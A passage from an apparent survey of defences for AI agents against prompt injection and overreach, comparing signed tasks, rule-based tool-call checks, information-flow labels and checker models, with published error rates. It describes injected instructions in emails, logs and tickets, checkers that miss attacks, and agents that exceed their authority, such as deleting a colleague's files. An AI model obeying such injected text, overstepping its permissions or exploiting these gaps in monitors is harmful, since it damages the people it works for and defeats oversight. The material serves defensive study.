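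In other designs, the agent never holds the credentials. In SUDP, according to the same survey, the user approves a standardised description of an operation. A separate custodian then checks the approval and uses the credentials to perform the matching operation. This would suit the restart example, because the company knows the operation in advance. It suits an open-ended investigation less well, since the user would have to approve each new step.

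*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Fernández-Fernández, 2026) adds privacy by using a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular request satisfies a policy. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private facts behind it. The proof of concept implements only selected parts of the model, and most companies have simpler gaps to close first.

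Muruaga measured the benefits and drawbacks of this kind of control. To test the checks independently of the model, he inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attack had already fooled the model. The program checked each call against the agent's scope, the declared purpose of the session and the actions already taken. This meant it could block an external email after the agent had read a confidential document, even though the agent was permitted to take each step separately.

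In AgentDojo, a test suite for agents, the success rate of data theft fell from between 75% and 100%, depending on the type of work, to zero. Checking actions against the declared purpose cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of attacks that manipulated data or actions from 90.5% to 12.1%. The remaining attacks probably used actions that the legitimate task also needed. Muruaga warns that broad categories of action make such overlap more likely. The guarantee against prohibited combinations also holds only if someone has listed them all.

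The checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases on an otherwise idle machine, which is negligible beside the time a model takes to respond. The larger drawback was that agents completed fewer legitimate tasks. Across 949 pairings of a legitimate task with an attack, the share completed fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. For an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a month, the smaller drop would leave about 860 more for people to finish. A company's own drop could be quite different, so it makes sense to measure it on ordinary work before switching the checks on everywhere.

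### NIST's work on agent identity

A buyer might prefer a product that meets a recognised standard, but NIST's project on agent identity is still at an early stage. In a concept paper published on 5 February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) asks basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

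In mid-November, NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". (The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the paper used "AI".) The centre had released a summary of the comments but not yet a draft project description. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains that the project eventually aims to produce a practical guide and a demonstration using commercially available technology. The law firm notes that the project excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so the guide may not help with a case like Unit 42's dishonest research assistant.

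NIST also asked industry in January for advice on securing agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) finds that Okta, Cloudflare, the OpenID Foundation and others wanted unique credentials for agents, limits on their authority and revocation "at machine speed". The filings generally treated NIST's existing digital identity guidelines as an incomplete foundation for agents. Some of these companies sell identity products and would gain from such requirements, but the requirements are sensible regardless.

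The finished guidance closest to this subject is on tokens in general, which NIST (2026) completed on 15 September. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that it covers how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. On agents specifically, NIST has so far published blog posts, most recently *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) on 27 October. Companies need not wait for the project to finish, because according to NIST's August post, existing standards already support short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens that work with only one service.

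### Failures in use

A signature is only as trustworthy as the system that signs. If the change-management system signs whatever anyone enters, an attacker can get a malicious task signed without forging anything, and the issuer rather than the agent becomes the confused deputy. The system has to check that each requester is allowed to ask for the task, and its key should be valid only for the kinds of task it handles.

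Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which ties a token to a key kept by its rightful holder, so that a thief cannot use the token alone. An attacker who controls the agent's machine may still be able to use both the token and the key. A stolen signing key is worse than a stolen token, because the attacker can write new tasks that pass every check. The company can detect such tasks if the issuer keeps a record of everything it signed, stored where the signing key gives no access, and someone regularly compares that record with what the agents did.

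Shared service accounts undo much of this work even when nobody steals anything. If four agents use one account, it needs the permissions of all four, and nobody can tell from the server's log which agent acted. The company may also hesitate to revoke the account in an emergency because that would stop all four. Enterprise Security Tech reports that guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners recommends giving each agent its own identity and narrow privileges. NIST warns against letting an agent use an employee's login, which makes the agent's actions look like the employee's.

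Elevated roles tend to stay in place after they are needed because removing them, unlike granting them, doesn't unblock anyone's work. If the credential has an expiry time, nobody has to remember to remove the role, but the credential remains valid if circumstances change sooner, for instance when a manager withdraws approval at 02:10. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can carry on after the agent above it has changed its plan, and that a message can stay in the queue after the approval behind it has ended. The program should therefore check with the issuer that the task is still valid immediately before any action that is hard to undo.

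Cancelling one task can also cut off an agent that other people still need. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a design that revokes a single link between agents and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as another valid chain of authority leads to it. A company that uses this approach should still give each task its own credential, or the agent could use its remaining access to finish the cancelled task.

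Some sources, such as members of the public who email the support mailbox and browsers that report errors to Sentry, cannot sign tasks. The receiving system can sign a message on arrival, but the signature proves only which route the message took. The program should let such a message trigger only what the company would allow any stranger to do, such as checking a server's status. For anything more, the agent can draft a task for an engineer to sign. The engineer should see the exact action, its targets, and the original message, not just the agent's summary.

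## Checking commands against fixed rules before they run

An agent working on a properly signed task can still choose a dangerous command, such as restarting billing-1 during a payment run. To prevent this, the company needs rules about individual commands and ordinary code that checks every tool call the model proposes against those rules.

The checking code sits between the model and its tools. It compares each proposed call with the rules, then runs or refuses it. Even if a convincing ticket or log misleads the model, the code still applies the same rules. But the check is only as good as those rules, and somebody has to write them. The code may also have very little information about why the model proposed the call.

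### Permission rules for tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that checks an agent's tool calls against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and sets conditions on the arguments. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. When the agent proposes a call, the system checks the rules that forbid the tool before those that allow it, and blocks any call that no rule covers. When it blocks a call, it sends the agent an error message with the reason, so the agent can try another way to finish the job.

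Writing a separate list of rules by hand for every request would take too long, so a language model drafts one from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside. The model can also propose changes as the job goes on. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that a colleague has emailed. The first list of rules allows only a search for that email. In the email, the colleague asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. In one of the recent messages, an attacker asks the agent to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, and a misled model might propose allowing that too.

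Progent doesn't try to tell the honest proposal from the dishonest one. It uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions mechanically, to compare the old rules with the new. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that a policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change needs no approval if the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows, so the agent's permissions can shrink without anyone noticing. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval.

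This guarantee does not cover the first policy, which a model writes and may make too broad. The approver may also accept an expansion that they should have refused. The guarantee also assumes that the user's request is honest.

On AgentDojo, attacks on a GPT-4o agent succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On the test suite Agent Security Bench (ASB), the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Progent had little effect on the share of tasks completed in either. These scores are dated because GPT-4o is an old model. They came from a setting that imitated a careless user by automatically approving every policy expansion. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of policy updates were expansions.

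Without any later updates, the first policy cut attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. A team that finds the update step too complicated could leave it out and keep most of the protection, at least for agents whose tasks are clear from the start. Rules also lowered the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4, which already resisted attacks fairly well, from 6.8% to 0.5%.

### Permissions that end with the task

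Phone apps usually keep a permission once the owner has granted it. An agent that works across several apps can therefore collect far more access than any one job needs. In *Who Grants the Agent Power?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose tying permissions to the task instead. Their system, AgentSentry, turns the user's command into a structured description of the task, then uses that description and prewritten templates to build a temporary set of rules. Each rule specifies an agent, a resource, an operation and the task it belongs to.

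A separate layer intercepts every action the agent attempts and blocks it unless a rule allows it. These permissions expire when the task ends.

In the demonstration, a user asked an agent on an Android emulator to register for an app, which required fetching a verification code from an email. The email also told the agent to forward private messages to the attacker. AgentSentry had briefly allowed the agent to read emails from the expected sender but not to send any, so it blocked the forwarding and let the registration proceed. The researchers report no benchmark scores, so AgentSentry's attack success rate can't be compared with Progent's.

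The templates are probably the most useful part for an operations agent. Most tickets fall into a few types, such as restarts, clean-ups and password resets, and an engineer can write a careful template for each. A model then has to choose the right template and fill in the details, which leaves less room for error than writing the rules from scratch.

Cai and colleagues do not explain who decides that a task has ended. If the agent decides, an attacker who keeps it busy also keeps its permissions active, much as in OWASP's maintenance-window scenario.

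### A plan made before reading anything

Another approach is to fix the agent's steps before it reads any text that an attacker could have written. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must have no way of triggering a harmful action. In one of these patterns, plan-then-execute, the model writes a list of tool calls from the user's request, and the program runs only those calls.

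Their example is an assistant that must send today's schedule to the user's boss. The plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, because the plan, including the boss's address, is fixed before the assistant reads the calendar. The entry can still change what the email says.

The plan often has to include values that are not yet known. *IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) handles this by drawing the plan as a graph. Each point is a tool call, and an arrow from one call to another means the second needs the first one's result. The agent works through the graph in order and fills in missing arguments as results arrive. An and colleagues tested IPIGuard on AgentDojo with six models and report a better balance between security and completed tasks than earlier defences achieved.

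Some jobs also turn out to need an extra lookup, so IPIGuard lets the agent add steps that only read information, but never steps that change anything. An and colleagues consider the extra reading safe, but a request to read a web page can carry stolen data in the address. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats every web request as a possible leak, and mentions OpenAI agents that wrote to a public wiki even though they had permission only to read the web. An owner who adopts IPIGuard's rule should limit which sites the agent can read.

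A fixed plan is weakest when the attacker wants to use the same tool as the user. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the plan already includes a payment, and an attacker only has to change the account number. IPIGuard has the model respond to any instruction it finds in the data with a separate tool call, which the program pretends to carry out. With the instruction apparently handled, the model is then supposed to fill in the real payment correctly. This depends on the model behaving as expected, so it offers less certainty than the graph does.

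### Tracking where data came from

To protect the account number as well, the program has to track where each value came from. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, and Microsoft's FIDES both do this. They build on a two-model design that Simon Willison described in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and can call tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers by variable name, without seeing their contents.

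In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a small program. As the program runs, CaMeL checks each tool call against security policies that depend on where the call's arguments came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that merely permits email, where a misled agent could still send out sensitive data in a plausible message. The origin checks are necessary because separating the two models does not stop an attacker from influencing the quarantined model's answers, as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out.

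Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give FIDES a more general system of labels. Every piece of data carries one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. Anything derived from two pieces of data, x and y, gets a label that combines theirs:

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

A result that combines two sources is untrusted if either source is untrusted. Only people whom both sources' labels permit may read it. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dina may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

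Just before each tool call, code checks the labels against a policy. An action with serious effects can run only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take it or, under a stricter policy, its arguments. A message can be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. The guarantee requires correct labels, trustworthy tools and an honest user, but it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

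One careless read could make everything the agent does afterwards untrusted. FIDES avoids this by automatically storing untrusted results in variables and showing the planning model only the variables' names. If the plan depends on the contents, the planner can query the quarantined model, which must return one of a fixed set of answers. For example, before creating a calendar event, the planner can check whether an email contains a meeting request and get back only yes or no. An attacker can still make that answer wrong but can't put an instruction in it.

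Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, so these scores are also out of date. 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without checks, and none succeeded against FIDES with its checks on. On an unweighted average across the suite's four work settings, the ordinary agent completed about 84% of tasks and FIDES about 50%. With the same checks but without the hidden variables, the ordinary agent completed about 42%. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, used the variables better and narrowed the gap in task completion.

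### One ticket and three deletions

Suppose the invented company's agent receives the ticket "clear old logs on host A". The company normally keeps logs for 30 days. Its engineers have written these rules for clean-up tickets, and the code tries them in order:

| Order | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | Forbid deleting anything outside the reports log folder |
| 2 | Forbid deleting logs if an outsider's text could have influenced the age limit |
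| 3 | Allow reading the company's retention policy, and listing or reading the files in that folder on host A |
| 4 | Allow deleting logs in that folder on host A that are at least seven days old |
| 5 | Block everything else |

Rule 4 has a limit of seven days rather than 30 so that the agent can still help when a disk is nearly full.

The agent looks up the company's retention policy, lists the folder and proposes deleting logs older than 30 days. Neither prohibition applies, and rule 4 allows the deletion.

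This frees less space than the model predicted, so it proposes deleting some old database backups on the same machine. Rule 1 blocks the call, and it works just as well against a mistake like this one as against an attack. Rule 5 would also have blocked the deletion, but rule 1 will still apply if somebody later adds a broader permission below it. The code has to work out which file a path leads to before it applies rule 1, because a path that begins in the log folder can end somewhere else.

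The agent then opens a recent log to find out why the disk filled up so quickly. A visitor to the company's website has inserted a one-line warning in it that the disk will fail unless all logs older than seven days are deleted immediately. The model proposes a second deletion with a limit of seven days. Rule 2 blocks the command, although its tool, host, folder and age limit all satisfy rule 4. If it had run, the company would have lost about three weeks of records, perhaps including those of the attacker's earlier visits.

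Progent's rules could express everything in the table except rule 2, because they compare names and values but don't record where a value came from. FIDES's labels would supply that record, but they would also block some harmless commands. Once the model has read the log, any limit it chooses might reflect what it read, so the code has to block even a sensible limit of 30 days. The agent can avoid this by choosing the limit before it opens the log or by leaving the log's text unread in a variable, though it didn't need to read the log at all for this ticket.

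### Guarantees and lost usefulness

Researchers disagree about how much loss of useful work is acceptable in exchange for such protection. The published results come from different models and tests, so the rows below don't form a ranking.

| Design | Model and test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 1.0%, down from 39.9% | Little change |
| FIDES | GPT-4o, AgentDojo | None, down from 152 | About 50%, down from 84% |
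| CaMeL | GPT-4.1, tasks that depend on what the agent reads | None | 116 of 1,215 runs |
| Trident | Four models, ReplanInject | None when a person could approve actions | 54% to 74% under attack |
| Flowsh | GPT-6.2 Sol, office tasks | None of 40, down from 51 of 51 | 59%, down from 94% |
| ATrust | Five models, AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 0.18% to 4.48% | Higher than with no defence in eight of ten settings |

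Flowsh provides the best evidence for the advocates, and it used a current model. Kim and colleagues designed it to extend FIDES-style labels to the command line. They assumed that once the attacker's text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote. Every attack succeeded against an agent with no real restrictions, and none succeeded against Flowsh. A defence that passes this test doesn't get weaker when somebody finds a more persuasive wording, and it doesn't need retesting against every known trick each time the vendor changes the model.

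The critics object to the work such rules leave unfinished. In the same experiment, when nobody was available to approve blocked actions, Flowsh completed 30 of 51 runs, against 48 for the unrestricted agent. It completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all six that combined untrusted data with public information, but only six of the 27 that mixed untrusted and confidential data, because the code could not rule out that an outsider's text was causing a leak. With an approver who always made the right decision, it completed 45 of the 51 runs.

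Some tasks are harder still because the user makes the next step depend on something the agent hasn't read yet. *Trident* (2026) describes a user who receives a caterer's email forwarded by their manager and tells the assistant to take care of whatever request it contains. The agent can't know what to do if it plans before reading the email, but if it plans afterwards, it may pay an attacker who has inserted a new account number. CaMeL's very low completion count in the table comes from tasks of this kind.

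An and colleagues think users should not give such instructions. That is reasonable advice for a bank transfer, but it rules out much of what people want agents to do. *ATrust* (2026) argues that fixed boundaries stop agents from using evidence they need, and proposes a boundary that adapts to the task. The table shows how much this helps agents complete tasks. But about one attack in 22 (4.48%) succeeded, and an attacker who can file tickets repeatedly needs only one success.

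Trident tries to keep a guarantee while letting the agent learn something from untrusted text. Like FIDES, it gives the planner only answers from a fixed list, but it also charges each answer to a budget. A yes-or-no answer costs one bit, and a choice among eight costs three. A second budget covers signals such as failed queries, which an attacker could also use to steer the agent. If the budgets are β and σ bits, the attacker can steer the agent into at most

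2^(β+σ)

different courses of action, with everything else held the same. A total of three bits allows eight. The researchers proved this limit and checked the proof by computer. It doesn't make all eight courses harmless, so an administrator's fixed policy also applies to every call. The limit does give a reviewer something definite to examine, which is rare in this field.

Someone also has to write and maintain the rules. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, warns that a mistake in a policy can create a security hole or stop the agent from working. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Progent, whose guarantees depend on complete and correct rules, and adds that a malicious tool result could lead the model that updates those rules to loosen them. If a person has to approve any expansion of permissions,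 that person would also have to miss the change for the attack to succeed. Shi and colleagues did find that handwritten rules could reduce attack success on ASB to zero. However, most failures of the model's own rules had involved malicious tools that closely resembled legitimate ones, so whoever wrote the rules by hand had to know in advance which tools to trust.

FIDES and CaMeL both need somebody to decide which sources count as trusted. CaMeL also writes its plans in a limited form of the programming language Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that the language's flexibility makes strong guarantees about data harder to obtain. The checks also take time. Flowsh needed 0.4 to 1 second for each command, compared with less than 0.1 second for the unrestricted agent, and completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer overall.

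How much these restrictions limit an agent's usefulness to a company depends mostly on the agent's work. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks and found that in 5% of office tasks and about 44% of banking tasks, the right steps depended on what the agent read. Restarts and log clean-ups probably resemble the office tasks in this respect. For an agent that does little else, a fixed plan and a short list of rules should block few tickets, and refusing those seems acceptable. An agent that investigates unknown faults can't follow a fixed plan. It may be better to give it wide permission to read within the company's own systems and almost none to change anything, then pass its proposed repair to a second agent that works from fixed templates.

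### Harm that the rules allow

A rule can be too broad even if it looks specific. Permission to run shell commands is the usual example, because one command can start many other programs. Goel gave an agent based on GPT-5.1 a shell along with simpler tools for reading and writing files. The agent behaved unsafely in four of ten runs on a task that needed only the file tools. Removing the shell from such an agent is easier than listing every dangerous command. If an agent needs a shell, the rules should cover what a command changes as well as its name.

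Commands that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant whose plan allows it only to find and move files. A malicious document could still get it to find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. Both commands are in the plan, so a check on the list of tools would pass. Similarly, several payments can each stay under a limit while their total exceeds it.

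To catch these cases, the code has to record what the agent has already done. Trident's policies can restrict the order and number of calls and compare a new call with earlier ones. Muruaga's checks, described earlier, did something similar when an agent read a confidential document and then sent an email. In the log example, the engineers could limit how much the agent may delete in one day across all tickets. If they counted separately for each ticket, an attacker could get around the limit by filing several.

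Files can change between the check and the command. The code may confirm that a folder contains only old logs, and another program may then save something important there before the deletion starts. A command may also do more than its text suggests, because it runs a script that someone has since edited. Flowsh, by Kim and colleagues, runs the command on a temporary layer over the real files instead of predicting its effects. It then examines what changed and applies the changes only if the rules or the user allow them. Otherwise it discards them all, because keeping only some could leave files that don't match.

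This works only for actions that the program can hold back. A web request can't be recalled once a server has received it, so Flowsh checks each request before sending it. Payments and emails need the same check. The original files may change during a long wait for the user's approval, so the code should compare them again before it applies anything. For simple operations, the safest option is a purpose-built tool that checks each file's age and location at the moment it deletes the file.

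For an agent that works from a queue, the most serious gap is that these designs don't protect against a task that was hostile from the start. Progent and FIDES assume an honest user, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a fixed plan does not protect against instructions in the request itself. These designs came mostly from research on personal assistants, where the request comes from the assistant's owner, but a ticket can come from anyone who can write to the queue. If the program treats an attacker's ticket as the user's request, a model drafts the rules or the plan from that ticket as trusted text, and the code then enforces what the attacker wanted.

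An intruder could file the ticket "Clear old logs on host A" to remove evidence of a break-in, and every step of the task would follow the rules. Requiring proof of who issued the task would stop an intruder with no right to request clean-ups, but not one who had taken over an engineer's account.

Some rules should therefore stay the same whatever the ticket asks for. Progent supports fixed policies that a task's own rules can't override, and Trident's administrator sets limits that even the user can't waive. The company could use such a limit to forbid deleting any log until a copy exists on a server that the agent can't reach. If the agent then cleared host A for the intruder, a record of the break-in would survive.

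## Asking a second model or a person to judge an action

Fixed rules work for log clean-ups because engineers can specify the folder, the host and the age limit in advance, but they can't do this for every decision. Suppose an employee asks the agent to tidy a shared drive, and the agent proposes deleting a folder of old drafts. The agent has permission to delete files there, but whether it should delete these depends on what the employee meant and who still needs them. Something has to judge the action before it runs, and companies use a second language model, a person or both.

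### Does the action serve the task?

The same deletion can be routine in one task and disastrous in another, so a second model can't always tell whether an action is harmful from the action alone. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) proposes asking whether the action helps with something the user requested. In its example, a user wants the preparation steps for one dish on a menu, and the menu's footer contains an instruction to add cost breakdowns for every dish. The instruction looks harmless, but the agent should ignore it because it contributes nothing to the request.

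Task Shield uses a model to extract every instruction from each message, including tool results. The model scores each instruction from 0 to 1 for its contribution to each of the user's requests. For example, looking up free meeting rooms scores highly when the user wants to book one. If an instruction's scores add up to zero, Task Shield sends the agent a warning that restates the user's goals. It also blocks any tool call that fails the check.

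On AgentDojo, Task Shield cut the success rate of the strongest attack on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 2.1%. The share of user tasks completed during attacks rose from 50% to 70%, because the agent no longer abandoned its work to follow the attacker. These results are mainly of historical interest because they come from old models and one test suite. Later checkers use much the same criterion, however.

The question is useful only if the task itself is legitimate. Jia and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to complete a to-do list, which contains an electricity bill and some shopping. The items on the list become the task, so the checker has to accept them, and it would probably also accept an item that an attacker had added. A hostile ticket passes this check for the same reason that it passes rules drafted from the ticket, so the program has to verify who issued the task before a second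 model can usefully compare actions with it.

### What the second model reads

A checker that reads the same hostile web page as the agent may be misled by the same text. In Google's Chrome browser, a "User Alignment Critic" reviews the actions of an agent that can click and type on websites. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that the critic receives only metadata about a proposed action and no unfiltered web content. It can veto the action and tell the agent why, and after repeated failures the agent can return control to the user. Google Cloud describes the veto as instant, but Parker gives no figures for missed attacks, false blocks or delay.

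Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a second model called a classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The program removes tool results because hostile text usually arrives in them, and it removes the agent's explanations so that a misled agent can't persuade the classifier to allow a bad action.

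The second model judges an action in two stages. The first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at length, but only about actions the first flagged. On ordinary work, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%.

Hiding tool results from the judge also hides useful facts. For example, a command may cancel a computing job by its number, while only an earlier tool result shows who owns the job. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested several judging models that had the task's limits in writing. The models approved 60% of the job cancellations that broke those limits when they couldn't see tool results, and 4% when they could.

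The program can avoid some of this trade-off by looking up the important fact itself and passing on only that fact. Anthropic has moved in this direction. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier is now told whether a code repository is public before the agent sends code there, and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

When one agent gives a job to another, the second agent receives it as a user's message, so everything in it looks authorised. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when the job is handed over, while the original user's messages are still available for comparison. A company whose planner agent passes tickets to executor agents needs the same check.

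*Spider-Sense* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instructs the agent to watch for anything suspicious in the request, its plan, its actions and its tool results. The system checks an item only when the agent flags it, comparing it with a library of known attacks and sending unclear cases to a model for closer analysis. The agent then decides whether to continue, a decision that the designers of Chrome's critic and auto mode deliberately took away from the agent. This saves time because most steps get no separate check, but an agent that has believed a false fault report may see nothing to flag.

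### Published error rates

The figures below come from different tests and measure different things. An attack can fail because the agent ignores it, so an attack success rate is usually lower than the share of harmful actions a checker misses.

| Checker | Missed attacks | False blocks | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | 2.1% of attacks succeeded | No rate given, but more tasks completed | No figure given |
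| Chrome's critic | No figure given | No figure given | No figure given |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 17% of 52 real overreaching actions, 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data leaks | 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls | No figure given |
| Spider-Sense with Qwen-max | 13.6% of attacks succeeded | 10.4% | 8% |
| Spider-Sense with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.5% of attacks succeeded | 19.1% | 37% |

Spider-Sense's main attraction is its low delay; two rival systems in the same tests made the agent take roughly three to five times as long. But it would wrongly stop between 10% and 20% of the legitimate work in its test set, which included 153 harmless requests written to resemble attacks. The 8% delay that Yu and colleagues emphasise applies only to the weaker of their two results on attacks.

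Anthropic's 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it sometimes accepted a phrase like "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to overwrite the project's history.

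Anthropic later had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the classifier with artificial examples. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is weaker evidence for the classifier than it seems, because only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with the checks switched off, and the attacks had been tuned against an older model.

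### Limits that nobody wrote down

Yang and colleagues reported less favourable results in November 2026. They gave Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code ordinary operations work, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and recorded how each product's checker responded when its agent exceeded its authority. In one example, a user asks the agent to remove old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approves.

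The checkers approved 54% of such actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of legitimate actions. Claude Code's figure is based on only 24 actions, and none of the tasks involved an attacker. Still, Anthropic says its classifier treats anything the user did not specify as unauthorised, yet here it approved about half of the agent's wrong guesses.

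For 132 of the 143 excessive actions, the checkers had no rule to apply, because nothing in the request or the tool results showed that the action was forbidden. The researchers then added one sentence to each request naming the permitted environment, owner and software component (or, for some tasks, the protected branches of code), and resubmitted the same actions. Misses fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20% to 26% for Codex. False blocks fell to 3% or less.

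A stronger judging model did not help in the same way. Codex's checker approved 77 of 84 excessive actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because that model refused to answer the second-stage question, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False blocks on one set of 224 legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134.

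The written limits helped the agents even more than the checkers. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no excessive actions in 384 runs. The sentences came from the test's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a company's own instructions often won't be. The signed tasks described earlier already have fields for the action and its targets, which the program could pass to the checker along with the request.

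A checker can also recognise that an action lacks permission and still approve it. Codex rates each action for authorisation and risk. In one run with the written limits, it rated 30 excessive actions as low authorisation and medium risk, then approved 16 of them, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. A company that sets up its own checker should have it block any unauthorised action, however small the risk appears.

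### Five hostile actions among 10,000

Even an accurate checker produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, five of them hostile, and the checker detects 95% of hostile actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On an average day it flags

0.95 × 5 = 4.75 hostile actions, and

0.01 × 9,995 ≈ 100 harmless ones.

The checker raises about 105 alarms a day, of which 4.5% are real. It also misses one hostile action every four days on average.

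A higher detection rate hardly changes the number of alarms. Raising the rate from 95% to 99% would add one real alarm every five days, though it would also stop most of the attacks that would otherwise be missed. Lowering the false-alarm rate to the 0.4% that Anthropic measured would remove about 60 alarms a day.

The owner can also check fewer actions. Suppose only 500 of the 10,000 could do serious harm, because they delete data, change permissions or send something outside the company. Suppose also that all five hostile actions are among them. With the same error rates, the checker would raise about ten alarms a day, and half would be real. That estimate is optimistic, because risky but legitimate actions look more like attacks than routine ones do. If the false-alarm rate on those 500 were 10%, the checker would raise about 54 alarms, roughly half the original number.

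*Parallax* (2026) describes a system that blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions when its injection classifier checked every type of action. It blocked none when the types that caused most false alarms skipped the classifier and went to a second model instead. The classifier had learned from examples of attack text, so it misclassified ordinary file operations and emails.

Claude Code skips its classifier for tools that only read, and for edits to files within the project. The exemption for reading suits an agent that reads only the company's own systems. The exemption for edits relies on developers reviewing them later, so an owner who copies it should still have the classifier check edits to configuration files, because of the delayed commands described earlier.

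False alarms matter less if the agent can recover from them. When Claude Code blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent usually finds another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts a person or, if nobody is present, stops the agent. An agent working through tickets overnight would usually be stopped, leaving the morning staff with unfinished work rather than questions to answer.

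### Why people approve dangerous requests

OWASP's threat guide lists two ways to defeat a human reviewer. In Overwhelming Human in the Loop (T10), reviewers face more decisions than they can consider properly. Many approval systems create the conditions for this even without an attacker. In Human Manipulation (T15), attackers exploit a person's trust in an agent.

Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission requests in Anthropic's earlier count and 97% by August 2026. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before it started work, so they do read and object when a decision seems worth making.

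Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in a practice environment. Once in each session, the program replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers' own systems were not at risk, so the experiment probably underestimates how well an engineer looking after a live database would review actions. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss on these grounds, and it suggests that asking a person for a hundredth approval in one day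 provides very little protection.

The agent's own account makes the reviewer's job harder. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people completed realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed that anything was wrong, and technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent. The researchers concluded that a warning should interrupt the work and be easy to verify.

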